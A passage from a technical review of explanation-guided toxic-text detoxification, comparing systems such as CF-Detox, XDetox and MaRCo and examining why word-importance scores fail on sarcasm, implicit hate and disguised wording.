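CF-Detox preserved the most content on all three sets and beat MaRCo on both measures. Choosing between CF-Detox and CondBERT involves a trade-off. On DynaHate, CF-Detox left 17.1% of the texts toxic, compared with only 7.7% for CondBERT, but it kept 86% of the words, compared with 64%. CF-Detox might suit a website that suggests rewordings, since users can reject bad ones, while CondBERT might suit automatic cleaning.

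Many of the 17.1% are probably texts on which the two classifiers disagree, because the search stops as soon as its own classifier labels the text non-toxic. The percentages also don't show how much toxicity each system removed, because Bhan and colleagues give no result for the original texts. The second classifier may label some of those non-toxic even before rewriting, most likely the mild remarks in MAgr.

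CF-Detox made the texts less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the wording a lower probability. Its rewrites had 1.24 times the perplexity of the originals on DynaHate and 2.04 times on MAgr. MaRCo and ParaGeDi lowered perplexity on all three sets. Bhan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the small language model that CF-Detox uses for infilling. Another likely reason is that CF-Detox replaces each chosen token with exactly one other, whereas MaRCo's models can fill a gap with several words or none.

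Five annotators also ranked the four systems' rewrites of 20 texts from each dataset by toxicity, with ties allowed. They ranked CondBERT's rewrites as the least toxic on DynaHate and MAgr, which matches the classifier's results. On SBF they ranked CF-Detox, MaRCo and ParaGeDi equally. But on DynaHate they found the rewrites from CF-Detox and MaRCo less toxic than those from ParaGeDi, whereas the classifier had classified 89.9% of ParaGeDi's rewrites as non-toxic and only 70.2% of MaRCo's. Twenty texts are too few to settle which ranking is right, but the two evaluations support each other less than Bhan and colleagues claim. The annotators ranked only toxicity, so the only evidence that CF-Detox preserves meaning is from automatic scores.

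### Do the importance scores differ?

Bhan and colleagues ran CF-Detox with three kinds of importance scores and two classifiers, BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT. The table gives the percentage of words left unchanged.

| Test set and classifier | Attention | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, BERT | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| DynaHate, DistilBERT | 87.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
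| MAgr, BERT | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MAgr, DistilBERT | 71.4 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| SBF, BERT | 88.7 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| SBF, DistilBERT | 89.0 | 89.3 | 88.4 |

They reason that a method that finds the decisive words should need to change fewer of them, and conclude that integrated gradients target toxicity most accurately. The results hardly support this conclusion, because integrated gradients rank first alone in only three of the six rows and lead attention by at most 0.6 points. In 20-word comments, that lead means changing one fewer word in about every eight comments.

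The number of changes is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because it depends on which replacements the language model generates and when the search stops, as well as on the importance scores. A deletion test such as comprehensiveness would measure faithfulness more directly.

Attention's results were more consistent. In all six settings, its rewrites were the most similar to the originals but the least likely to pass the second classifier, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. So attention again looks slightly worse at finding toxic words, though probably much better than random scores would be.

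### How XDetox fills the gaps

After XDetox masks the tokens with high DecompX scores, it fills the gaps with MaRCo's infilling step, which uses three versions of the language model BART. The non-toxic model (the expert) and the toxic model (the anti-expert) receive the masked text. The base model receives the original text and so tends to copy it.

Hallinan and colleagues combine the three models' scores for each possible next word:

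$$P = \text{softmax}\bigl(z + \alpha_1 z^{+} - \alpha_2 z^{-}\bigr)$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. They chose weights by trying up to 648 combinations of settings on validation texts. For the Microaggressions set, $\alpha_1$ is 1.5 and $\alpha_2$ is 4.25, so the anti-expert has the most influence. With these weights and some invented scores, the formula works like this:

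| Original word | Candidate | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | idiot | 6 | 1 | 3 | −5.25 |
| idiot | legend | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| attachment | attachment | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| attachment | meeting | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4.50 |

The base model scores the original word, "idiot", much higher than "legend", but the anti-expert's score counts against "idiot", so the software chooses "legend". If the software has masked the harmless word "attachment" by mistake, the expert and anti-expert each score the two candidates equally, and the software restores "attachment" because the base model scores it higher.

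XDetox produces three candidate sentences in this way, adds up the DecompX scores of all the tokens in each, and picks the sentence with the lowest total. Because DecompX scores for the toxic class add up to the classifier's raw score, this presumably selects the candidate that the classifier scores as least toxic. This selection could be done without word-level explanations, so they make a difference only in the masking step.

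### Where XDetox's improvement comes from

XDetox without reranking differs from MaRCo mainly in how it chooses the words to mask, so comparing the two gives an idea of what the explanations contribute. These are the average Perspective scores on the test texts, as Lee and colleagues measured them:

| System | MAgr | SBF | DynaHate | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.258 | 0.342 | 0.555 | 0.738 |
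| CondBERT | 0.152 | 0.207 | 0.296 | 0.199 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.209 | 0.226 |
| MaRCo | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.261 | 0.294 |
| XDetox without reranking | 0.110 | 0.147 | 0.209 | 0.200 |
| XDetox | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.189 |

On DynaHate, the new masking lowers toxicity from MaRCo's 0.261 to 0.209, and reranking lowers it to 0.197. About 80% of the improvement over MaRCo comes from the masking, compared with 79% to 90% on the other sets. Hallinan and colleagues reported 0.277 for MaRCo on DynaHate, but Jigsaw keeps updating Perspective, so the 0.261 from the newer run is the fairer comparison.

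XDetox could also have scored lower by masking more words. Lee and colleagues don't report how many words either system masked, but they do report BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. On DynaHate, BLEU was 0.688 for MaRCo and 0.719 for XDetox without reranking, and XDetox's BLEU was also higher on the other three test sets. XDetox thus kept more of the original wording, which makes heavier masking an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, though, because the infilling step restores some masked words. Lee and colleagues also tuned XDetox's masking threshold for each test set but left MaRCo's at 1.2. A stricter test would have both systems mask the same number of words in every text.

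Surprisingly, CondBERT and XDetox without reranking score almost the same on the Jigsaw comments in toxicity (0.199 and 0.200) and BLEU (0.691 and 0.692), though XDetox's output is more fluent. CondBERT's learned word weights apparently find the right words in openly toxic comments about as well as DecompX does. On the other three sets, XDetox's output is clearly less toxic, so explanations of a classifier may help more when the toxicity is less obvious. But the two systems also fill gaps differently, and none of these sets is purely implicit. Some of XDetox's low toxicity scores come from deleting the name of the group under attack, which doesn't necessarily repair the sentence.

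Lee and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare rewrites of 75 texts from each set. The workers preferred XDetox to all three older systems for both low toxicity and fluency, but some of its leads were only one or two percentage points. With about 225 judgments per comparison, leads that small could easily be due to chance.

### More faithful scores and better counterfactuals

If importance scores guide the search, more faithful scores should produce better counterfactuals. In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on news articles and film reviews, though not on toxic text. They used simple gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP to find the words that mattered most to a BERT classifier, then listed these words in a prompt that asked a large language model to change the text's category. The prompt also included worked examples, drawn automatically from counterfactuals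 that had changed BERT's classification.

Wang and colleagues ranked the four methods by faithfulness and by the quality of the resulting counterfactuals. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with the results of removing one word at a time. On the news articles, the ranking by sufficiency matched the ranking by quality exactly. On the film reviews, the rankings by the other two measures were close to the ranking by quality. They conclude that faithfulness and quality are strongly correlated.

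Four methods are too few to show this convincingly. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24. With three measures and two datasets, at least one exact match would occur by chance about 23% of the time if the six comparisons were independent. Different measures also did well on the two datasets, which is odd. The paper is inconsistent about which methods are the most faithful, since its results favour LIME and SHAP but its conclusion lists LIME and integrated gradients.

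Some results also go against the claim. With the largest language model, the news articles changed category 77% of the time when the words were chosen with simple gradients, the least faithful method, and 45% of the time with LIME. The edits with simple gradients were also nearly three times as extensive as those with LIME. The number of worked examples mattered more than the important words. With LIME, halving the number of examples lowered the success rate from 45% to 18%, while leaving out the important words lowered it only to 41%.

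A side result from Wang and colleagues is more useful for detoxification. They tried an earlier method that prompts the language model itself to list the important words, and the small model Llama3-8B listed words that weren't in the text for 64.5% of the news articles. Importance scores from a classifier can't have this problem. A larger model would presumably make the mistake less often, and software can easily check whether a word occurs in the text.

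### Rewriting the whole text

Large language models can also rewrite a whole comment without marked words to guide them. The closest comparison of this approach with explanation-guided editing used smaller models trained on pairs of toxic and polite sentences. Lee and colleagues combined non-toxicity, similarity and fluency into a joint score. On ParaDetox, a collection of such pairs, XDetox scored 0.69 and the best trained rewriter scored 0.74. On a second collection, XDetox tied with the best trained rewriter at 0.70. XDetox had not trained on either collection, so targeted editing was still competitive with these systems in 2024.

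PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) is a competition that includes larger models. Teams had to detoxify sentences in 15 languages, with training pairs for nine. The scores below come from a language model that the organisers trained on human ratings from the previous year.

| System | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without | English |
|---|---|---|---|
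| Human rewrites | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.846 |
| Highest-scoring team | 0.812 | 0.722 | 0.893 |
| mT0, trained on pairs | 0.768 | 0.641 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 0.715 | 0.662 | 0.858 |
| o3-mini, prompt only | 0.676 | 0.559 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.770 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.558 | 0.525 | 0.453 |
| Unchanged text | 0.432 | 0.429 | 0.370 |

In English, GPT-4 and o3-mini scored higher than the human rewrites using only a prompt. Deleting every word that appears on a list of toxic words was barely better than leaving the text unchanged. One of PAN's examples shows why. The human version changes "he had steel b\*lls too!" to "he was brave too!" Deleting the vulgar word leaves "he had steel too!", which makes no sense, and replacing only that word would not be much easier. The rewrite also has to replace "had" and "steel", although neither is toxic.

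These results don't show how CF-Detox or XDetox would have done, since the deletion baseline has no replacement step. But the competition ought to suit word-by-word editing, because PAN restricted it to explicit toxicity. It excluded sarcasm and passive aggression because such texts are hard to make non-toxic while keeping their content. If whole-text rewriting does better even on explicit toxicity, targeted editing needs some other advantage, such as changing very little or showing the user which words caused the problem. The models in the table are also old, and current ones would probably do better in the languages where GPT-4o and o3-mini did poorly.

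### Listing the toxic words in the prompt

A language model can also be told which words are toxic and still be free to rewrite the whole sentence. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) looked up the words of each comment in a list of toxic expressions and named any matches in the prompt. They tested this in the same 15 languages.

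| Model and prompt | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with toxic words listed | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with toxic words listed | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The joint score also includes a measure of how much the wording overlaps with other text. GPT-4.1-mini's joint score rose even though its rewrites became more toxic. The model changed less of the text, which helped the other measures more than it hurt non-toxicity. This is the same trade-off as between CF-Detox and CondBERT.

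The list may not have caused the improvement. The plain prompt contained only an instruction to detoxify the sentence, while the prompt with the list also included an instruction to keep the meaning and style similar. That instruction alone could have made the model's edits more cautious. El Attar and colleagues' tests with fine-tuned models are better evidence, because training on sentence pairs teaches a model to keep the meaning regardless of the prompt. For the multilingual model Aya-101 with lightweight fine-tuning, listing toxic words raised non-toxicity from 0.66 to 0.71 and similarity from 0.89 to 0.91.

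A word list misses any toxic word it doesn't contain. The list had 3,390 entries for English but only 133 for Hindi, and El Attar and colleagues left out implicit toxicity. Importance scores could be used to choose the words instead, as in Wang and colleagues' work on news articles. This would combine an explanation of the classifier with the fluency of a large language model. The benefit might be small in English, where listing toxic words raised GPT-4.1-mini's joint score only from 0.52 to 0.53, compared with a rise from 0.25 to 0.48 in Arabic.

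### Rewriting training text

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cleaning a language model's training text, where developers can't check every rewrite by hand. A language model rewrites the whole text, and the software intervenes at each word the model is about to write. The system never masks toxic spans, although the paper presents it as locating and rewriting them.

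Like MaRCo, the system uses a second model trained on toxic text. At each step, it measures the difference $\delta$ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

It then selects the words that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and lowers their scores:

$$z'_i = z_i - \gamma\,\lvert z_i^{\text{toxic}}\rvert$$

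$\gamma$ is close to zero where the two models largely agree, which leaves the rewriting model almost unconstrained. Where they disagree, the software suppresses more words, and more strongly. MaRCo's weights, by contrast, stay the same throughout a text.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and trained the older language model GPT2-XL on the result. They gave the model prompts about social groups and generated 25 continuations for each. Before the training, 54% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Afterwards, 18% did, compared with 42% for the best earlier methods. The training made the model's output less varied, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 31.8% to 30.8%.

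In a separate comparison, rewriting with a prompt alone lowered the toxicity figure only to 48%, while adding word-by-word suppression lowered it to 26%. The rewrites' average similarity to the original texts was about 0.85 both times. Choosing the best of three rewrites by both toxicity and similarity then raised similarity to 0.87 but also raised the toxicity figure to 28%. XDetox's reranking, which considers only toxicity, instead lowered toxicity and slightly reduced BLEU on every test set.

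The suppression helped a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters but had almost no effect on one with 7 billion. Listing toxic words likewise helped GPT-3.5-turbo much more than GPT-4.1-mini. Both results suggest that stronger models need less help avoiding explicit toxicity.

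## Sarcasm and other toxicity that no single word carries

Target-then-replace works only if the importance scores identify the words that cause the offence. With implicit toxicity, this can fail in four ways. The classifier may miss the toxicity, leaving no toxic label to explain. It may correctly label the text toxic, but for a reason unrelated to the offence. It may respond to a combination of words, which single-word scores describe badly. Or the offence may depend on knowledge that isn't in the text.

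### The classifier misses the toxicity

A classifier can be highly accurate and still miss many toxic comments. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments. It correctly classified 94% of 4,000 other comments but missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. Accuracy was high mainly because 92% of the comments were harmless. Dhara and Sheth describe the missed comments as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context.

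Software can still calculate importance scores for the words in a comment that the classifier missed, but these scores mean little. Suppose a sarcastic comment of 15 words gets a toxicity score of 0.08 and an empty text gets 0.02. The Shapley values of the 15 words add up to only 0.06. One word will still rank first, but its lead will be tiny unless large positive and negative values cancel out. Dhara and Sheth call the importance scores for missed comments "weak and diffuse", although they base this on selected examples and don't measure it.

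Classifiers do much worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate in ParsHate. Bokaei and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Gemma 3 on four fifths of the tweets and tested them on the rest. Both models had an F1 of about 84 on explicit hate, but only 4.4 (Llama) and 6.2 (Gemma) on implicit hate. Llama found 3.7% of the roughly 43 implicit tweets in the test set, which is one or two tweets. Its F1 was 2 for cultural and historical references, 4 for sarcasm and figurative language, and 5 for other indirect hate. Gemma's results had the same order, but these differences mean little with so few tweets.

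Tweets with implicit hate were 7% of the hateful tweets but 31% of those that Llama missed. They were 22% of those missed by GPT-5, which had no training on ParsHate. Bokaei and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 finds more implicit hate, but its share could be lower partly because it missed more explicit hate than Llama did. Its overall recall was 11 points below Llama's. GPT-5 also mistook harmless irony for hate, flagging a tweet that called the Iran nuclear deal so great "that we're still searching for its results". The annotators considered this criticism without hostility.

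Lowering the toxicity threshold would catch some of the missed comments. But a threshold low enough to catch a sarcastic insult that scores 0.08 would also flag many harmless comments, and the software would rewrite those too.

### The verdict is right for the wrong reason

A classifier can recognise sarcasm from words that often accompany it. *Interpretable Multi-Head Self-Attention model for Sarcasm Detection in social media* (2021) describes a model that detects sarcasm rather than toxicity. In the sentences shown, the model's attention was highest on words such as "just", "again" and "totally", and on exclamation marks. The paper presents this as a success, since these words do hint at sarcasm.

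They are the wrong words to rewrite, though. Deleting "totally" from "You're totally the first person to think of that" leaves the mockery in place. The detector's score might well fall anyway, and software that checked only the score would then report a successful rewrite.

Other explanations of sarcasm detectors mostly highlight tokens that carry no meaning. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, trained Llama 2 on political Reddit comments that the commenters had labelled as sarcastic or not. The model was right 83.5% of the time, about as often as the average human labeller. When they applied integrated gradients to some of its predictions, most of the credit went to tokens such as the marker at the start of the text and the line breaks in the prompt, so the scores don't show which words to change. This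 doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because language models can gather information about a whole text at such positions.

Gole and Miranskyy also computed SHAP values, estimates of Shapley values, which one person interpreted. For one sarcastic reply that the model missed, the reply's second word counted towards sarcasm, but the post being replied to counted more strongly against it. *Interpretable Bangla Sarcasm Detection using BERT and Explainable AI* (2023) shows LIME's highlights for four inputs, two of them sarcastic. Few studies measure whether such highlights match the words that people would mark. The human marks in ParsHate would allow such a test for implicit hate, although disagreements among the annotators would limit how well any method could score.

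A single word can also cause a sarcastic comment to be classified as toxic. Dhara and Sheth found that when the classifier wrongly classified a comment as toxic, SHAP sometimes put most of the weight on one word, such as a swear word or a political term. One of these comments sarcastically remarks that Hillary Clinton "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". This counts as an error because the comment was labeled non-toxic, but a reader who finds the sarcasm insulting would consider it toxic. If the classification came from "deplorable" alone, replacing that word would lower the score and leave the sarcasm intact. Names of groups can cause similar errors.

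### Words that are toxic only together

Even a classifier that responds to the right words can be hard to explain if it responds to them jointly. Take two short insults, "human garbage" and "stupid idiot", with these invented toxicity scores:

| Words kept | "human garbage" | "stupid idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only the second | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

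"Human garbage" is toxic only because of the combination. In "stupid idiot", either word is enough.

Occlusion removes one word from the full text and scores that word by how much the toxicity score drops. Removing either word from "human garbage" lowers the toxicity score from 0.9 to 0.1, so each word gets 0.8. Removing either word from "stupid idiot" leaves the toxicity score at 0.9 because the other insult remains, so each word gets 0.

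A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. In "human garbage", each word adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its average is 0.4. In "stupid idiot", each word adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which also averages 0.4.

All four words have the same Shapley value, but the two insults need different edits. Changing one word repairs "human garbage", for example by writing "human being", while both words in "stupid idiot" have to change. Any method whose scores add up to the total difference of 0.8 and that treats the two words alike has the same limitation, because it has to give each word half. LIME also gives each word 0.4 if all copies of the text have equal weight. Giving more weight to copies that resemble the original moves its scores towards those of occlusion.

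Occlusion distinguishes the two cases, but it gives both insults in "stupid idiot" low scores, as it did in "You clown, you idiot". Comparing occlusion scores with Shapley values is more useful. If a word's occlusion score is higher than its Shapley value, the word is probably toxic only in combination with others. If the score is lower, other words would probably keep the text toxic if that word were removed.

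This matters more for some detoxifiers than for others. CF-Detox runs the classifier after each replacement, so the results would show that one change is enough for "human garbage". A detoxifier that masks every word above a threshold, as XDetox does, would change both words in either insult.

The scores become even harder to use when more words are involved. If a comment is toxic only when ten particular words are all present, and its score then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, each word has a Shapley value of 0.08. A threshold of 0.25 would miss them all. Each word also has an occlusion score of 0.8, as if it alone were toxic. A real classifier is unlikely to need all ten words, but sarcasm often involves several. "Great job, it only took you four tries to spell your own name" is insulting because it praises someone for barely managing something trivial. *Reasoning with Sarcasm by Reading In-between*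 (2018) argues that sarcasm relies heavily on such contrasts between words and phrases, which ordinary attention doesn't explicitly capture.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example from film reviews: "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" changes a classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score words individually give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither is a word of praise. The praise comes from the double negative, which a list of single-word scores can't represent.

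### Scoring phrases and combinations

The simplest remedy is to remove whole phrases instead of single words. In "You speak well for an Arab guy", from ToxiFrench, removing the last four words together would show that they turn the compliment into an insult. A 20-word comment contains 210 phrases, counting single words and the full text, so testing them all takes about ten times as many classifier runs as ordinary occlusion. Longer phrases tend to lower the score more simply because they remove more, so the software also needs a rule that favours short ones, such as choosing the shortest phrase whose removal makes the text non-toxic. Phrase occlusion can't isolate words that are far apart, such as "Great job" and "spell your own name".

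An interaction score measures what two words do together beyond what they do separately. For words $i$ and $j$ in the company of a set $S$ of other words, it is

$$\gamma_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

where $v$ is again the classifier's score when the text keeps only those words. For "human garbage", this gives $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8$. For "stupid idiot", it gives $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$. A positive score means that the words need each other, a negative one means that they duplicate each other, and zero means that their effects simply add up.

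In a longer text, the score depends on which other words are present, so the Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\gamma_{ij}(S)$$

In the earlier example "Wrong again, idiot", the interaction between "wrong" and "idiot" is −0.08 without "again" and −0.14 with it. The average, −0.11, is negative because "wrong" adds less next to an insult.

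Calculating this exactly requires the classifier's score for every combination of words, as Shapley values do. The number of interactions also grows quickly if they can involve more than two words. A 20-word comment has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for scoring interactions stop being practical at about 20 words.

SPEX gets around this limit by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It hides words in patterns designed to let it work out the important combinations from the classifier's responses, without testing each one. Error-correcting codes recover a message from a noisy signal in a similar way. For a 100-word text and combinations of up to five words, SPEX still needs about 20,000 classifier runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

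ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. They therefore hide random sets of words, train a collection of decision trees to predict the model's responses, and read the important combinations from the trees. "Human garbage" fits the pattern, since each word has its own score and the pair also has a joint effect. At the most thorough setting in their main comparison, a 20-word comment would take about 700 runs. That is practical for a website suggesting a rewording to one user, but cleaning millions of texts this way would take a lot of computation. The method reproduced models' responses 15% to 25% more faithfully than single-word scores, but Butler and colleagues tested it on film reviews, question answering and image captions, not on toxic text.

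A hierarchical explanation shows how the parts of a text combine. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build one from the top down with a method called HEDGE:

1. Start with the whole text as a single span.
2. Find the point where the two sides of a span interact least, and split the span there.
3. Score each new part by how strongly the classifier would favour its original verdict if it saw only that part.
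4. Repeat until only single words are left.

For the negative film review "a waste of good performance", LIME picks out "waste", while HEDGE ranks "waste of good" highest, which shows that "good", normally a word of praise, is part of the complaint. Words of praise could be part of the criticism in a sarcastic compliment too.

To reduce computation, HEDGE considers only a few neighbouring spans when it calculates an interaction. It also forms spans only from adjacent words, and *PE* (2024) argues that this can lose connections between distant parts of a text. *PE* proposes a faster method that can also group non-adjacent words.

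It isn't clear that HEDGE finds important words better than LIME. Chen and colleagues deleted the words that each method scored highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. For BERT on one set of film reviews, it fell by 0.479 with HEDGE and only 0.134 with LIME. In a similar comparison in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), LIME was slightly ahead, with an average of 56.2 points against 54.7 for HEDGE. The results evidently depend a lot on the setup. Deleting individual words also doesn't test the main advantage of a hierarchy, which is that it shows phrases.

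Another option is to give each word two scores. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, estimate how often changing a word changes the classifier's verdict (its necessity) and how often the verdict stays the same when the word is kept but others change (its sufficiency). Each word in "human garbage" has high necessity and low sufficiency, while each word in "stupid idiot" has low necessity and high sufficiency. To make the replacements sound natural, they generate them with a language model trained on harmless texts. They use about 100 altered versions of the text per word, many of which count towards the scores of several words.

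In their results for hateful test sentences, the name of one religious group had an average SHAP value of 0.39 with one classifier and 0.37 with another, but its sufficiency was 0.82 with the first and 0.41 with the second. The first classifier was therefore much more likely to call a sentence hateful because of the name alone, which the SHAP values didn't show.

These methods describe a combination of words better than single-word scores do, but someone still has to decide what to change. If the classifier's score for the remark about spelling your own name depends on an interaction between the praise and the rest, removing "Great job" should lower the score, even though the remaining text is still an insult without the sarcasm.

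### The meaning depends on knowledge outside the text

One ParsHate tweet suggests letting "Hassan the 'key-maker'" and his friends come back, with Hassan waving his key up and down. Bokaei and colleagues explain that a key was the campaign symbol of Hassan Rouhani, a former president of Iran. A reader who didn't know this would find the tweet merely odd and miss that it mocks him. GPT-5 flagged the tweet as hateful, but Llama and Gemma did not.

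Analyzing the words alone can't supply the missing fact. If a classifier hasn't learned about the campaign, its importance scores can't show that "key" matters. If it has, "key" may get a high score, but the score doesn't explain the connection to anyone who hasn't heard of it. To check whether a classifier uses the allusion, one could swap in the name of a politician who has nothing to do with keys. If the toxicity score stays the same, the classifier is probably responding to something else.

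Gole and Miranskyy found a similar problem in their sarcasm detector. Under a post reporting that the actor Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton, someone replied, "I'm officially an atheist now". The model failed to detect the sarcasm. According to its SHAP values, the mention of Freeman counted towards sarcasm, but the mention of atheism counted more strongly against it. Gole and Miranskyy suggest that the model hadn't learned, or didn't use, the fact that Freeman had played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*. That is plausible, but the explanation comes from them and not from the SHAP values, so someone who didn't know the film could have looked at the same values without learning why the model failed.

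The model also makes the opposite mistake. It labelled the reply "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic, although its author had not marked it as such. Gole and Miranskyy note that many people believed in election rigging during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The same words could be mockery or a sincere complaint, depending on who wrote them and when.

A written explanation can include facts that highlights can't. *Nek Minit* (2025) has language models explain sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, with the option to answer that more context is needed. For comparison, one native speaker of each variety wrote explanations for 150 sarcastic texts. Given a "needs context" answer, a detoxifier could leave the text alone or ask the user. But every text in the test was sarcastic and called for an explanation, so the test can't show whether models give this answer at the right times.

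Written explanations also have a weakness that importance scores don't. Kang and colleagues note that a language model's explanation of its answer is more output from the same model, with the same limitations as the answer. A model could correctly explain the joke about Freeman without having used that knowledge to reach its answer.

### What models mark in implicit hate

ParsHate also gives some idea of how often these failures occur. Bokaei and colleagues compared the spans that their models marked in hateful tweets with the spans that people had marked. Llama's F1, calculated over tokens, was 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate, and Gemma's results were similar. On explicit hate, Llama usually found the right part of the tweet but marked too much or too little of it, which still earns partial credit. Its failures on implicit hate were different:

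| What Llama marked when it failed on implicit hate | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| The wrong part of the tweet | 12% |
| The whole tweet | 5% |
| A span that partly overlapped the right one | 3% |

In one tweet, the writer says that when Ebrahim Raisi, then a leading Iranian politician, gets emotional and speaks angrily, "he really gives off a sense of killing". The annotators marked the phrase about killing, but Llama marked nothing. When Llama marked the wrong part of a tweet, it usually chose a name or an emotional word instead of the phrase that made the tweet hostile.

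Most of these failures are probably of the first kind, in which the model doesn't recognise the hate at all. The 80% is close to the 83% of Llama's errors on implicit hate in which it classified the tweet as not hateful. The test included only hateful tweets, but that doesn't by itself tell the model that they are hateful. Bokaei and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the model was in effect told there was something to find, which is their reason for considering the result especially telling.

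The annotators also agreed less on implicit spans than on explicit ones, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. But that can't explain most of the gap if the model usually marked nothing.

The models marked these spans directly, so the results are evidence about locating toxicity in general, not about feature importance. Bokaei and colleagues suggest training future models on the human marks, so Llama and Gemma had probably learned only to recognise hate. Training them on spans might improve their scores.

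Even a model trained on marked spans has trouble with sarcasm. *MUTEX*, the March 2026 paper on toxic spans in Urdu, attributes 22.5% of its tagger's errors to sarcasm. Its examples include "Wow, what intelligence", used to call someone stupid. The paper elsewhere gives the same figure for sarcasm and implicit toxicity combined, so the exact share for sarcasm is uncertain. A separate review of 500 predictions attributes 28% of errors to toxicity that depends on context, including sarcasm, and another 12% to implicit toxicity.

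Sarcasm's 22.5% share of the errors doesn't show how often the tagger fails on sarcastic posts. If sarcasm also made up 22.5% of the toxic posts, the tagger would fail on it no more often than on other toxic posts. But the paper describes its posts as mostly direct insults and profanity, so sarcasm is probably much rarer than that, and the tagger probably fails on it unusually often. The paper also uses integrated gradients to show moderators which words influenced a prediction, but it doesn't report how well these highlights work on sarcastic posts.

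## Synonyms, disguised words and names of groups

A trained classifier can often recognise insults that word lists miss, such as "muppet" in "The referee is a muppet", because it treats words that people use in similar ways as similar. For the same reason, it can learn to treat the names of some groups as insults.

### How a classifier can recognise an unlisted insult

BERT's training on hidden words tends to give "idiot" and "muppet" similar internal vectors, since both fit into "You absolute ___". At the last step, a toxicity classifier typically multiplies the vector $h$ for the whole text by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant. For two texts with vectors $h$ and $h'$, the resulting logits can differ by at most

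$$|w \cdot h - w \cdot h'| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

If the training comments included "The referee is an idiot" but never the word "muppet", the classifier can still give "The referee is a muppet" nearly the same score as the first sentence, provided the two sentences' vectors are close together. CondBERT's learned word weights can't do this, because they treat every word as unrelated to every other.

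Words that fit the same context can differ in toxicity, though. "You absolute ___" can end in "legend" as well as in an insult. Word similarity can also be a weak guide to disguised wording. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. Their annotators found disguised wording in 44.8% of them, on subjects such as drugs and sex as well as in insults. One method compared the words in each post with known coded terms, using Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word a single fixed vector. It classified 51.5% of the posts correctly, fewer than the 55.2% it would have got right by labelling every post "nothing disguised".

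Firoozfar and colleagues kept all posts with the same search keyword in either the training data or the test data, and two simple classifiers trained on the posts still reached about 68%. One of these classifiers only counts words and has no information about synonyms, so it must have relied largely on the words around the unfamiliar term. This is good enough for classifying posts, but it is a problem for detoxification because an accurate explanation would highlight the surrounding words instead of the one that needs replacing.

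### New words and new meanings

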